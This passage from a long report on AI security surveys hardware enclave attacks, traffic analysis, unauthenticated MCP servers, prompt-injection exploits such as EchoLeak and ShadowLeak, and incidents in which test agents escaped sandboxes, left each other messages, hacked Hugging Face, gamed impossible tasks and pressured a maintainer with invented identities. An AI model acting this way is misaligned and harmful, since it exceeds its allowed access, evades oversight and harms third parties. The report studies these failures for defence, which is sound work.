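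The delay comes from communication between chips, since the calculations run at nearly full speed. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. A test program that sent about 181 instructions for each token took 2.41 times as long to run under protection. When the researchers bundled the instructions so the processor could send them all at once, the program took only 1.04 times as long.

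Asad and Grunseid work at a confidential-computing company, which would benefit from low figures, but they explain the unfavourable results as well as the good ones. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds.

Models can run much faster on protected GPUs than on protected CPUs. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a request to a model with eight billion parameters took 11.1 seconds on a protected Intel processor and 0.4 seconds on a protected NVIDIA GPU.

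### Attacks that need access to the machine

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access to it, to place a probe between the processor and a memory module (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). An earlier study had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

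The attack works because the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore learn to recognise values without breaking the cipher. The researchers used this to recover the attestation key of a fully updated Intel server and to extract signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD server.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one server, because its holder can sign attestations for a computer with no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran AI software outside any TEE, and the checks still passed. A user who relied on those checks would have sent prompts to the attacker.

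AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because AMD does not consider physical attacks a threat SEV-SNP should stop. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same view and that it has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

The DDRop attack, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, uses a device made from $159 worth of parts. The attacker needs one short visit to the server and then works entirely through software. The device makes the memory discard some of the data the processor sends, so the processor later reads an older value. The encryption doesn't reveal this, because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers read the memory of another protected virtual machine and gave a malicious virtual machine the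 fingerprint of a trusted one. A stricter optional mode of TDX would prevent an attacker from reading the memory but not from faking the fingerprint.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre's staff and guards. But cloud companies offer TEEs as protection from the cloud provider itself, whose technicians have physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery or a government could compel access.

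The danger is greatest in networks where anyone can contribute a server, because the attacker may own the machine. Chuang and colleagues, who broke into blockchain services of this kind, suggest accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Apple's list of Google hardware appears to serve a similar purpose.

### Attacks through software alone

Other attacks can be carried out without visiting the data centre. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describe ways to redirect signals inside an AMD system while it starts, so that the start-up checks succeed even though important protections are missing. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

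All three attacks require control of the host's software, which a rogue administrator at a cloud company might have. They also defeat SEV-SNP, which the audit of Google's service excluded. The auditors' favourable conclusion about insiders depends on SEV-SNP being secure. An administrator still may not be able to read the woman's transcript, since Google may have installed fixes or use unaffected processors, and it has other internal controls.

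*TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack that reveals prompts inside Intel's TDX. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the words determine which parts of the table it uses. The host can't read the protected memory, but it can observe which parts the tokeniser uses and infer the prompt from them.

*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent the attacks if developers follow Intel's guidelines, and that AMD considers the techniques known and out of scope. Both replies leave the problem to software developers.

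*OTRO* (2026) presents a tokeniser that hides its lookups but takes 19.3 times as long. Tokenising normally accounts for about 7% of the wait before an answer begins, so the whole wait becomes about 2.3 times as long if the other steps take as long as before.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a conversation without attacking the server at all. Most AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The usual encryption hides the words but not their length, because

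size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant

Packet sizes therefore show how long each piece is, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced it.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether a program could recognise a conversation's topic from its encrypted traffic. They asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained the program on the resulting traffic. For 17 of the models, they estimated that the program would find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic.

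The estimate is optimistic. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, the experiment can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and most alarms would be false.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to groups of agents. Its program correctly identified the model behind the traffic, out of ten, 97.7% of the time, and the kind of prompt the user had sent, out of six, 76.7% of the time. It identified which of ten kinds of task a group of agents was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still detect the task from one agent's traffic. However, the program was trained on examples of every possible answer, and all the groups used the same small model. Traffic from unfamiliar tasks and models would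 be harder to classify.

Providers can add random padding, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure weakened the attack but didn't stop it. A TEE doesn't help, because the leak occurs after the data has left the server.

### An agent inside sealed hardware

Like encrypted computation, even a flawless TEE does not protect against prompt injection. If the dinner assistant obeys a planted instruction to forward the inbox, the memory stays encrypted and the attestation stays valid, because the attacker has changed only the data that the approved software reads.

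Limiting outgoing connections, as Google's design does, helps protect a service that only returns summaries to a phone. An assistant that writes to other people must be able to send data out, so it also needs permissions and information-flow control. Attestation can make those controls more trustworthy by confirming that the running version of the assistant includes them.

Sealed hardware can also hide an agent's activity from people with good reason to monitor it. A cloud company can't inspect an agent that a customer runs in a rented TEE, even if the agent is attacking other computers. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's performance tools switch off much of their tracing on protected GPUs, because the traces could leak data. A provider can put automatic checks inside the TEE, as Google does with its content filter. But Google's servers keep user data only in memory and as briefly as possible,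 which leaves little for an investigator to examine later.

Monitors can still analyse the traffic. *ANT* (2026) provides recorded agent traffic so that organisations can learn to recognise what their agents are doing without reading the content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) objects that inferring topics "comes uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". The monitor and the eavesdropper rely on the same packet sizes and timing. Padding that hides the woman's questions about cancer from a stranger on a café's wireless network would therefore also make it harder for her employer to notice an agent copying company files.

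## Measurements and incident reports from systems in use

The attacks on trusted hardware require either a probe on the memory or control of a cloud company's server. Many of the services that agents use are far easier to get into, because they don't check who is calling.

### How many MCP servers check the caller

An MCP server offers agents tools, such as a search of a customer database. Some servers run on the user's own computer, but a remote server is open to the internet and needs to check who is using it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many remote servers make this check.

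The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that catalogue machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP. This produced 28,715 candidate addresses. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. When two researchers checked 100 of these by hand, they found one that wasn't an MCP server.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
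|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers checked at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer management system, and anyone who connected to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper doesn't say how many servers were checked, so readers can't estimate how many of the 3,233 servers expose real data. The search engines also can't reach servers behind company firewalls, which may be better or worse protected.

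The team then tested servers that use OAuth tokens in place of passwords. Of the 2,428, it kept the 1,118 that let new apps register automatically, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. It removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no login and 7 that behaved abnormally. It could not test another 573, including 316 with strict company access controls, so 119 remained.

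All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. By far the most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register an app and choose any web address to receive its login codes. An attacker can register their own address and send someone a login link. If the victim logs in and approves the request, the code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the victim's account. On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go.

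The result for these 119 servers probably doesn't hold for all 2,428. The researchers selected only servers with automatic registration, where the most common flaw lies, and excluded those with the strictest access controls. They found opportunities for theft but no actual thefts, because they stopped before taking over any real account. Such flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed.

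They attribute many of the flaws to haste. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, required no authentication. OAuth rules followed in March 2025 and changed twice more that year, and many developers seem to have built only what they needed to make connections work.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) went further in July 2026 by calling the servers' tools to see how they behaved. It confirmed 640 servers from eleven sources and tested 414, of which 91.8% had no OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%. The two samples came from different places, so the higher figure doesn't show that security got worse.

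Padilla's tests also uncovered 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools could run commands on the machine without any access control. Of 464 servers online in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but temporary demonstration servers would also disappear within days.

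Because of this turnover, even the total number of servers is uncertain. Wei and Xiong cite a count of 22,408 entries in a registry in August 2026, but an entry may not correspond to a server that anyone can reach. A statement that "40% of MCP servers" are open therefore needs a date and a description of the list of servers used.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's mail and documents to answer an employee's question. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending the employee an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw, called EchoLeak, as a combination of ordinary functions: Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the email's instructions, collected data from elsewhere in the company and put the data into a web request that the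 attacker could read. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

Nothing reliably stopped a stranger's text from directing Copilot's search, and nothing stopped the result from being sent out. Microsoft fixed the service and reported that it knew of no attacks on customers, so the only known theft took place in the researchers' own test. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the flaw, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in the sense that the flaw was in a real product. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but these scores describe what an attacker could do rather than any damage done.

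*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak. In February 2024, a researcher found that an email could make Copilot fetch data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which leaked the data if the user clicked on it. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. EchoLeak then worked without a click, and the three ReLeak attacks of 2026 used other ways to get data out of the same product. Each repair blocked one way of getting data out, but Copilot continued to read strangers' emails and private documents together.

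A similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research function, called ShadowLeak, was harder to notice. Hidden text in an email made the agent search a connected Gmail account for sensitive messages and send them to the attacker's web address. The agent sent them from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's network monitoring might not have recorded the transfer. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of public attacks.

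### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the agents ran on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and many of them used the same login for it.

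The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for the benchmark's answers, which they inferred might be stored at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained access to Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting several flaws in the site's software and using login tokens they had found, which users had accidentally made public.

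According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the site's production workers, which process datasets, and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to intervene:

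- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in the package service and using the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July.
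- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.
- On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, a new alert prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI to it.

The monitoring tool therefore worked in June, but the staff who received the alert treated it as a side effect of a hacking test. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

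The test itself also made trouble more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around a broken or impossible task.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and now runs risky model code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control. It also expanded automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI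 already knew what the monitor had to find when it made the calculation.

Customers don't use the models in this configuration. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software of its products reduced attempts to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that once the agents could run code, most of what they did relied on a more ordinary weakness, exposed service credentials. It recommends least privilege and credentials that expire quickly, since even a capable agent can't use an expired one.

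Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. Commercial models refused because the log was full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

### Two tests that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month, but no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

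According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

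The maintainer refused the code. Another person suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people's caution rather than a technical barrier.

The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. Some task instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, so AISI will also check that tasks are solvable. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

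Anthropic has reported four incidents in hacking tests that an outside partner built. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically runs new packages to check them, and the model's code took credentials from it.

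Limiting access to a short list of permitted addresses would have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests. It would have helped AISI less if the list had included GitHub, which is a common source of tools and is where the agent tried to insert its code. OpenAI already had such a restriction, but its agents escaped through the one service they were allowed to use.

### Passwords and screenshots

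Coding agents have also leaked data during routine work. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords, and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files, exposing production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system.

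The agent could access the passwords because they were stored among the settings it used for its work. Telling it to be more careful would have helped only briefly, since a warning from one session doesn't automatically carry over to the next. It would be safer to keep passwords in a separate service that connects on the agent's behalf, so the agent never reads them.

*AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on PixelLeak, a case in which AI agents left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data in public view. Screenshots are useful for showing a colleague that a page works, but they also capture everything else on the screen. A scanner that searches text for passwords will miss any in a screenshot unless it can also read images. Storing screenshots privately and deleting them soon afterwards would limit such leaks without anyone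 having to identify what each one contains.

### Why cars and robots collect so much

A machine that moves through a street or a home has to sense most of what is around it, whereas an assistant can plan a dinner without knowing why its user is busy on Tuesday. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres every second, so it needs new camera images many times a second. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane, so many automated cars also compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map. A household robot uses cameras and other sensors to avoid stairs, pets and feet, and it keeps a map of the rooms.

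The same data shows who was on the pavement, what is in someone's bedroom and when nobody is at home. Passers-by and visitors have usually not agreed to any of this. Data minimisation can limit what such a machine stores, how long it stores it and what it sends to the manufacturer, but it can do little about what the machine senses.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, sent data from several kinds of sensors and about its internal services to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. They argue that this violates the EU's data protection law, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data and notice to the people concerned. Their reading does not bind courts or regulators, and whether it is correct depends on how much of the data relates to identifiable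 people.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer account of the research, adds that the connections started within seconds of switching on the robot and that the servers were in China's network. The robot sent data about its physical state, surroundings and operation. Regular status data can help a manufacturer detect an overheating motor, so the transmissions alone don't prove spying. But an owner who doesn't know about them can't object or choose to keep the robot out of a confidential meeting.

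The team also partly broke the encryption of the robot's configuration, which relied on a fixed key. It still called the G1's security design the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot. In a second experiment, the researchers ran an AI security agent on the robot and had it prepare an attack on the manufacturer's cloud systems. An attacker can therefore use a robot inside a building as a computer as well as a camera. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, which has an interest in the paper's conclusion because the paper recommends AI security agents as a defence. However, anyone with a G1 can check the traffic.

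### When somebody else gets in

In May 2024 attackers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum cleaners, which have a camera and a microphone, in several US homes. They drove the robots around and shouted racist insults through the loudspeakers, according to reports by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Nobody knows how much the attackers watched before they used the loudspeakers. Ecovacs said they had probably used passwords stolen from other websites. The camera also had a PIN, but security researchers had already shown that only the phone app checked it, so an attacker could bypass it. Ecovacs promised a security update.

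In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible in cloud storage. For about 460,000 of them, the data included precise locations, from which an outsider could work out where people lived and worked. Cariad closed the gap after the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported it. Storing less precise locations or deleting them sooner would have reduced what was exposed, but better security in the cars would have made no difference because the data was in the cloud.

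### Security and recording rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a vehicle in countries that apply it. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks from development until after the sale. The manufacturer must also assess the risks for each vehicle type, monitor vehicles for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

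The regulation also requires vehicles to provide data that investigators can use to analyse an attack. Manufacturers therefore have to collect some vehicle data, but they must respect the privacy of owners and drivers when they monitor it. The regulation does not cover household robots or humanoids like the G1.

Other rules require a record of whether a person or the automated system was driving. Under UN Regulation 157, a car with an automated lane-keeping system must record when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The record contains events and times but doesn't have to include video. New cars in the EU also need an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. EU law forbids this recorder from storing anything that identifies the individual car or its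 owner.

These recorders are a good example of data minimisation, since an investigator can learn whether the driver or the system was in control without video of the street. But some accidents require more data. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A list of events would show a collision and a manoeuvre to the roadside, but not that a person was under the car.

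### When protection creates a physical hazard

The Cruise car's attempt to pull over was meant to be the safe response to a collision. Security and privacy measures can cause similar problems if they change what a machine senses or when it stops. The simplest case is delay, for which

extra distance travelled = speed × delay

If software takes 0.2 seconds to encrypt, check or blur each camera image before a car uses it, the car travels another 2.8 metres at 50 km/h, or 5.6 metres at 100 km/h, before it can react.

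Altered data can be as dangerous as late data. Adding three metres of random noise to a car's location would protect the driver's privacy only slightly, but it could put the car in the wrong lane on its own map. Blurring pedestrians' faces hides who they are, but also whether they are looking at the car. Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping the original data for steering and blurring or coarsening only the copy that the machine stores or sends. This doesn't make the current version drive worse, but it makes the manufacturer's data less useful for training the next one.

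Some security measures have to act on the control data itself. A car should reject a forged sensor signal, but if it rejects a genuine one by mistake, it may be unable to detect the road. It therefore needs a second sensor or enough remaining information to stop safely. A software agent can usually wait while somebody considers an approval request, but a walking robot that freezes while waiting may fall on the person next to it, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when a check fails.

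### Blocked attacks and undisclosed incidents

Incident reports contain few examples of controls that worked. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. Hugging Face's permissions stopped another agent from reading further secrets with credentials it had taken from a production machine. Both blocked attempts are public only because other controls failed. When a sandbox stops an attack completely, the only trace may be a line in an unpublished log. Five known breaches could therefore come from ten attempts or ten million, so the number of breaches doesn't show how often controls fail.

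AISI's report is more informative because it gives the number of runs. Agents on Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and agents on GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates don't apply to ordinary use because the filters were off and some instructions were wrong. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

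An organisation with good records can search them for incidents that went unnoticed. AISI has searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence about internet access in those tests, but not about harm that left no such sign or about systems whose owners keep no transcripts.

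Hugging Face found no bulk copying of databases in the logs it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that even a detailed investigation can only report on the records it has. Data may still have left by a route those logs didn't cover.

First accounts also tend to be incomplete. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described a "highly isolated environment" and didn't mention the warnings in May and June, which appeared in the technical report. A week after that statement, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with an update of seven bullet points from OpenAI. An early report may leave things out because the investigators don't know them yet, but readers usually can't tell if that is why. It wasn't the reason when Cruise's report to the federal safety regulator omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The car's cameras had filmed it, and in 2024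 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report.

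## Surveys and audits of how organisations protect AI systems

Incident reports cover organisations where something visibly went wrong. Surveys and audits cover many more, but they mostly record what organisations say about their own procedures. Those procedures matter because several incidents in 2026 involved ordinary lapses, such as shared logins and an alert that staff misjudged.

### Controls for a customer-service agent

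Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to answer customers' messages, look up orders and pay refunds of up to €50. The shop begins with an inventory of its agents, the tools and data each can reach, and the companies that supply them. The entry for this agent lists the order database, the payment service, the mail system and the model provider. Compiling the inventory may also reveal that the marketing department connected a second agent to the same database, which the shop must know before it can withdraw that agent's access.

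Next, the shop names an owner for the agent, such as the head of customer service. She decides what the agent may do, receives its alerts and can switch it off at any time without asking anyone.

The agent then gets its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a common shortcut in which people share their own passwords with agents. If the shop's agent used its owner's account, it could do everything she can do, and the records would list its refunds as hers. With a separate identity, the shop can also block the agent without locking her out. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, recommends tying each identity to facts that software can check, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The payment service would check these facts again before each refund and refuse it if somebody had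 altered the agent.

The agent's credentials should expire quickly. Many agents use an API key, a fixed password for software, which works for anyone who has it. If a thief finds a one-year key in a log file a month after it was issued, the key will work for another 11 months, whereas a 15-minute token would already have expired. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who controls the agent and receives each new token. NIST also recommends tying a token to a cryptographic key that its rightful holder must use with it, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

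Before launch, the shop writes an impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed, how badly, and what the shop will change in response. For example, a violent ex-partner who knows a customer's order number could ask the agent for her new delivery address. A purely technical test might miss this, because the order lookup would be working as designed. The shop could respond by having the agent show addresses only to logged-in customers. EU data protection law requires a similar assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

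Supplier checks cover whether the model provider keeps customers' messages, whether it trains on them, which subcontractors can read them and how soon it reports a breach. The shop should also try to connect to each MCP server without a login, since many remote servers don't require one.

The shop also has to rehearse cutting the agent off. If a hijacked agent copies five customer records a second, then

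records exposed = copying rate × time until access ends

A shutdown that takes 30 minutes exposes 9,000 records, and one that takes a minute exposes 300. Disabling the agent's account may not be enough, because many services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. The rehearsal should therefore measure when the order database starts refusing the agent's requests. The shop also needs staff who can answer customers while the agent is off, or the owner may hesitate to switch it off.

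These controls cover only the shop's own agent. A customer's shopping agent may log in with the customer's password, and NIST notes that companies may struggle to tell such an agent from a person.

### What the frameworks require

Most official US guidance on these controls is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, organisations assign responsibility for an AI system, describe its setting, measure its risks and act on them, but they have to work out the technical details themselves. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is much more detailed but wasn't written for agents. NIST is therefore preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one for single agents and another for groups of agents, but in late October 2026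 both were still only proposals. (Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed demonstrating how existing standards, such as OAuth, could work for agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources.

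*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but that the demonstration was still being planned in November. The demonstration will initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the furniture shop with its customers' agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, discusses design principles, but it is a blog post, not a standard. NIST (2026) has completed one related document, the final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which it published on 15 September.

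On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers risks from privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and unclear accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, stresses that organisations should not give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

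The furniture shop could follow this advice by having staff send the agent's draft replies for the first month and letting the agent handle refunds later. But the shop would have to decide for itself what counts as low risk, since one wrong refund of €50 is a small loss but 10,000 of them would cost €500,000.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting network access, running drills, building ways to stop agents quickly and working with outside auditors. It advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently.

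The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. A company could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when an attacker's emails made its agent leak customer data. A survey would also have to cover ordinary security incidents to capture such leaks.

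Companies can also seek certification under two international standards. ISO/IEC 27001, last fully revised in 2022, covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI. Both require the organisation to have a management system for assessing risks, assigning responsibilities, choosing controls, checking whether they work and correcting problems. ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, and a company must justify any it leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 adds requirements specific to AI, including an assessment of how a system could affect individuals and society. The shop would mainly use ISO/IEC 27001 to manage the agent's credentials and ISO/IEC 42001 to consider how the agent could affect the customer with the violent ex-partner.

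### What a certificate proves

To certify a company, an outside auditor reads its documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It shows that the auditor found a working management system within the stated scope. The company proposes that scope, so a certificate may cover its head office and leave out its new agent. An auditor may also confirm that the shop wrote an impact assessment but miss that the assessment overlooked the ex-partner.

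Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Its models later broke into real systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had misconfigured. This shows that a certified company can still have serious incidents, though it doesn't prove that the certificate was undeserved or useless.

Researchers would have to compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies to find out whether certification reduces harm. No such study appears to exist for ISO/IEC 42001. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic technical controls, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably explain part of the difference, but careful companies are also more likely to seek a certificate. A trial that offered free certification to randomly chosen companies could separate the two effects.

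### What companies report about themselves

Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10% said yes. The figure rose to roughly 17% when the Bureau asked instead about AI in any business function, and much of the increase probably came from the new wording. Neither question shows whether a business uses an agent with access to customer records or a chatbot that helps write advertisements.

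Breach surveys have similar problems. For the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,180 businesses, and 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Most of that 43% reported phishing, so an attack may have been only a fraudulent email that an employee deleted. A company with poor monitoring notices fewer attacks and so looks safer in the results.

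An earlier British government survey of AI security, from 2024, covered about 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Nearly half had no security measures specifically for AI, though some of these may have protected it with general measures, such as passwords and permissions. The survey predates the widespread use of agents.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations. Of these, 13% reported a breach of AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The sample included only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so the 13% doesn't apply to companies in general.

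The finding that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls comes from only about 78 organisations, and it can't show by itself that these controls prevent breaches. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked them, the controls would have made no difference. If the figure was only 50%, the case for access controls would be much stronger, though careful companies may also differ in other ways.

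### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Audits can reveal more than surveys because somebody checks the systems. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes the security of nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The design follows the principle of zero trust, under which no program gets access merely because it runs inside the company's network. It has four layers:

1. A sandbox separates each agent from the machine's operating system.
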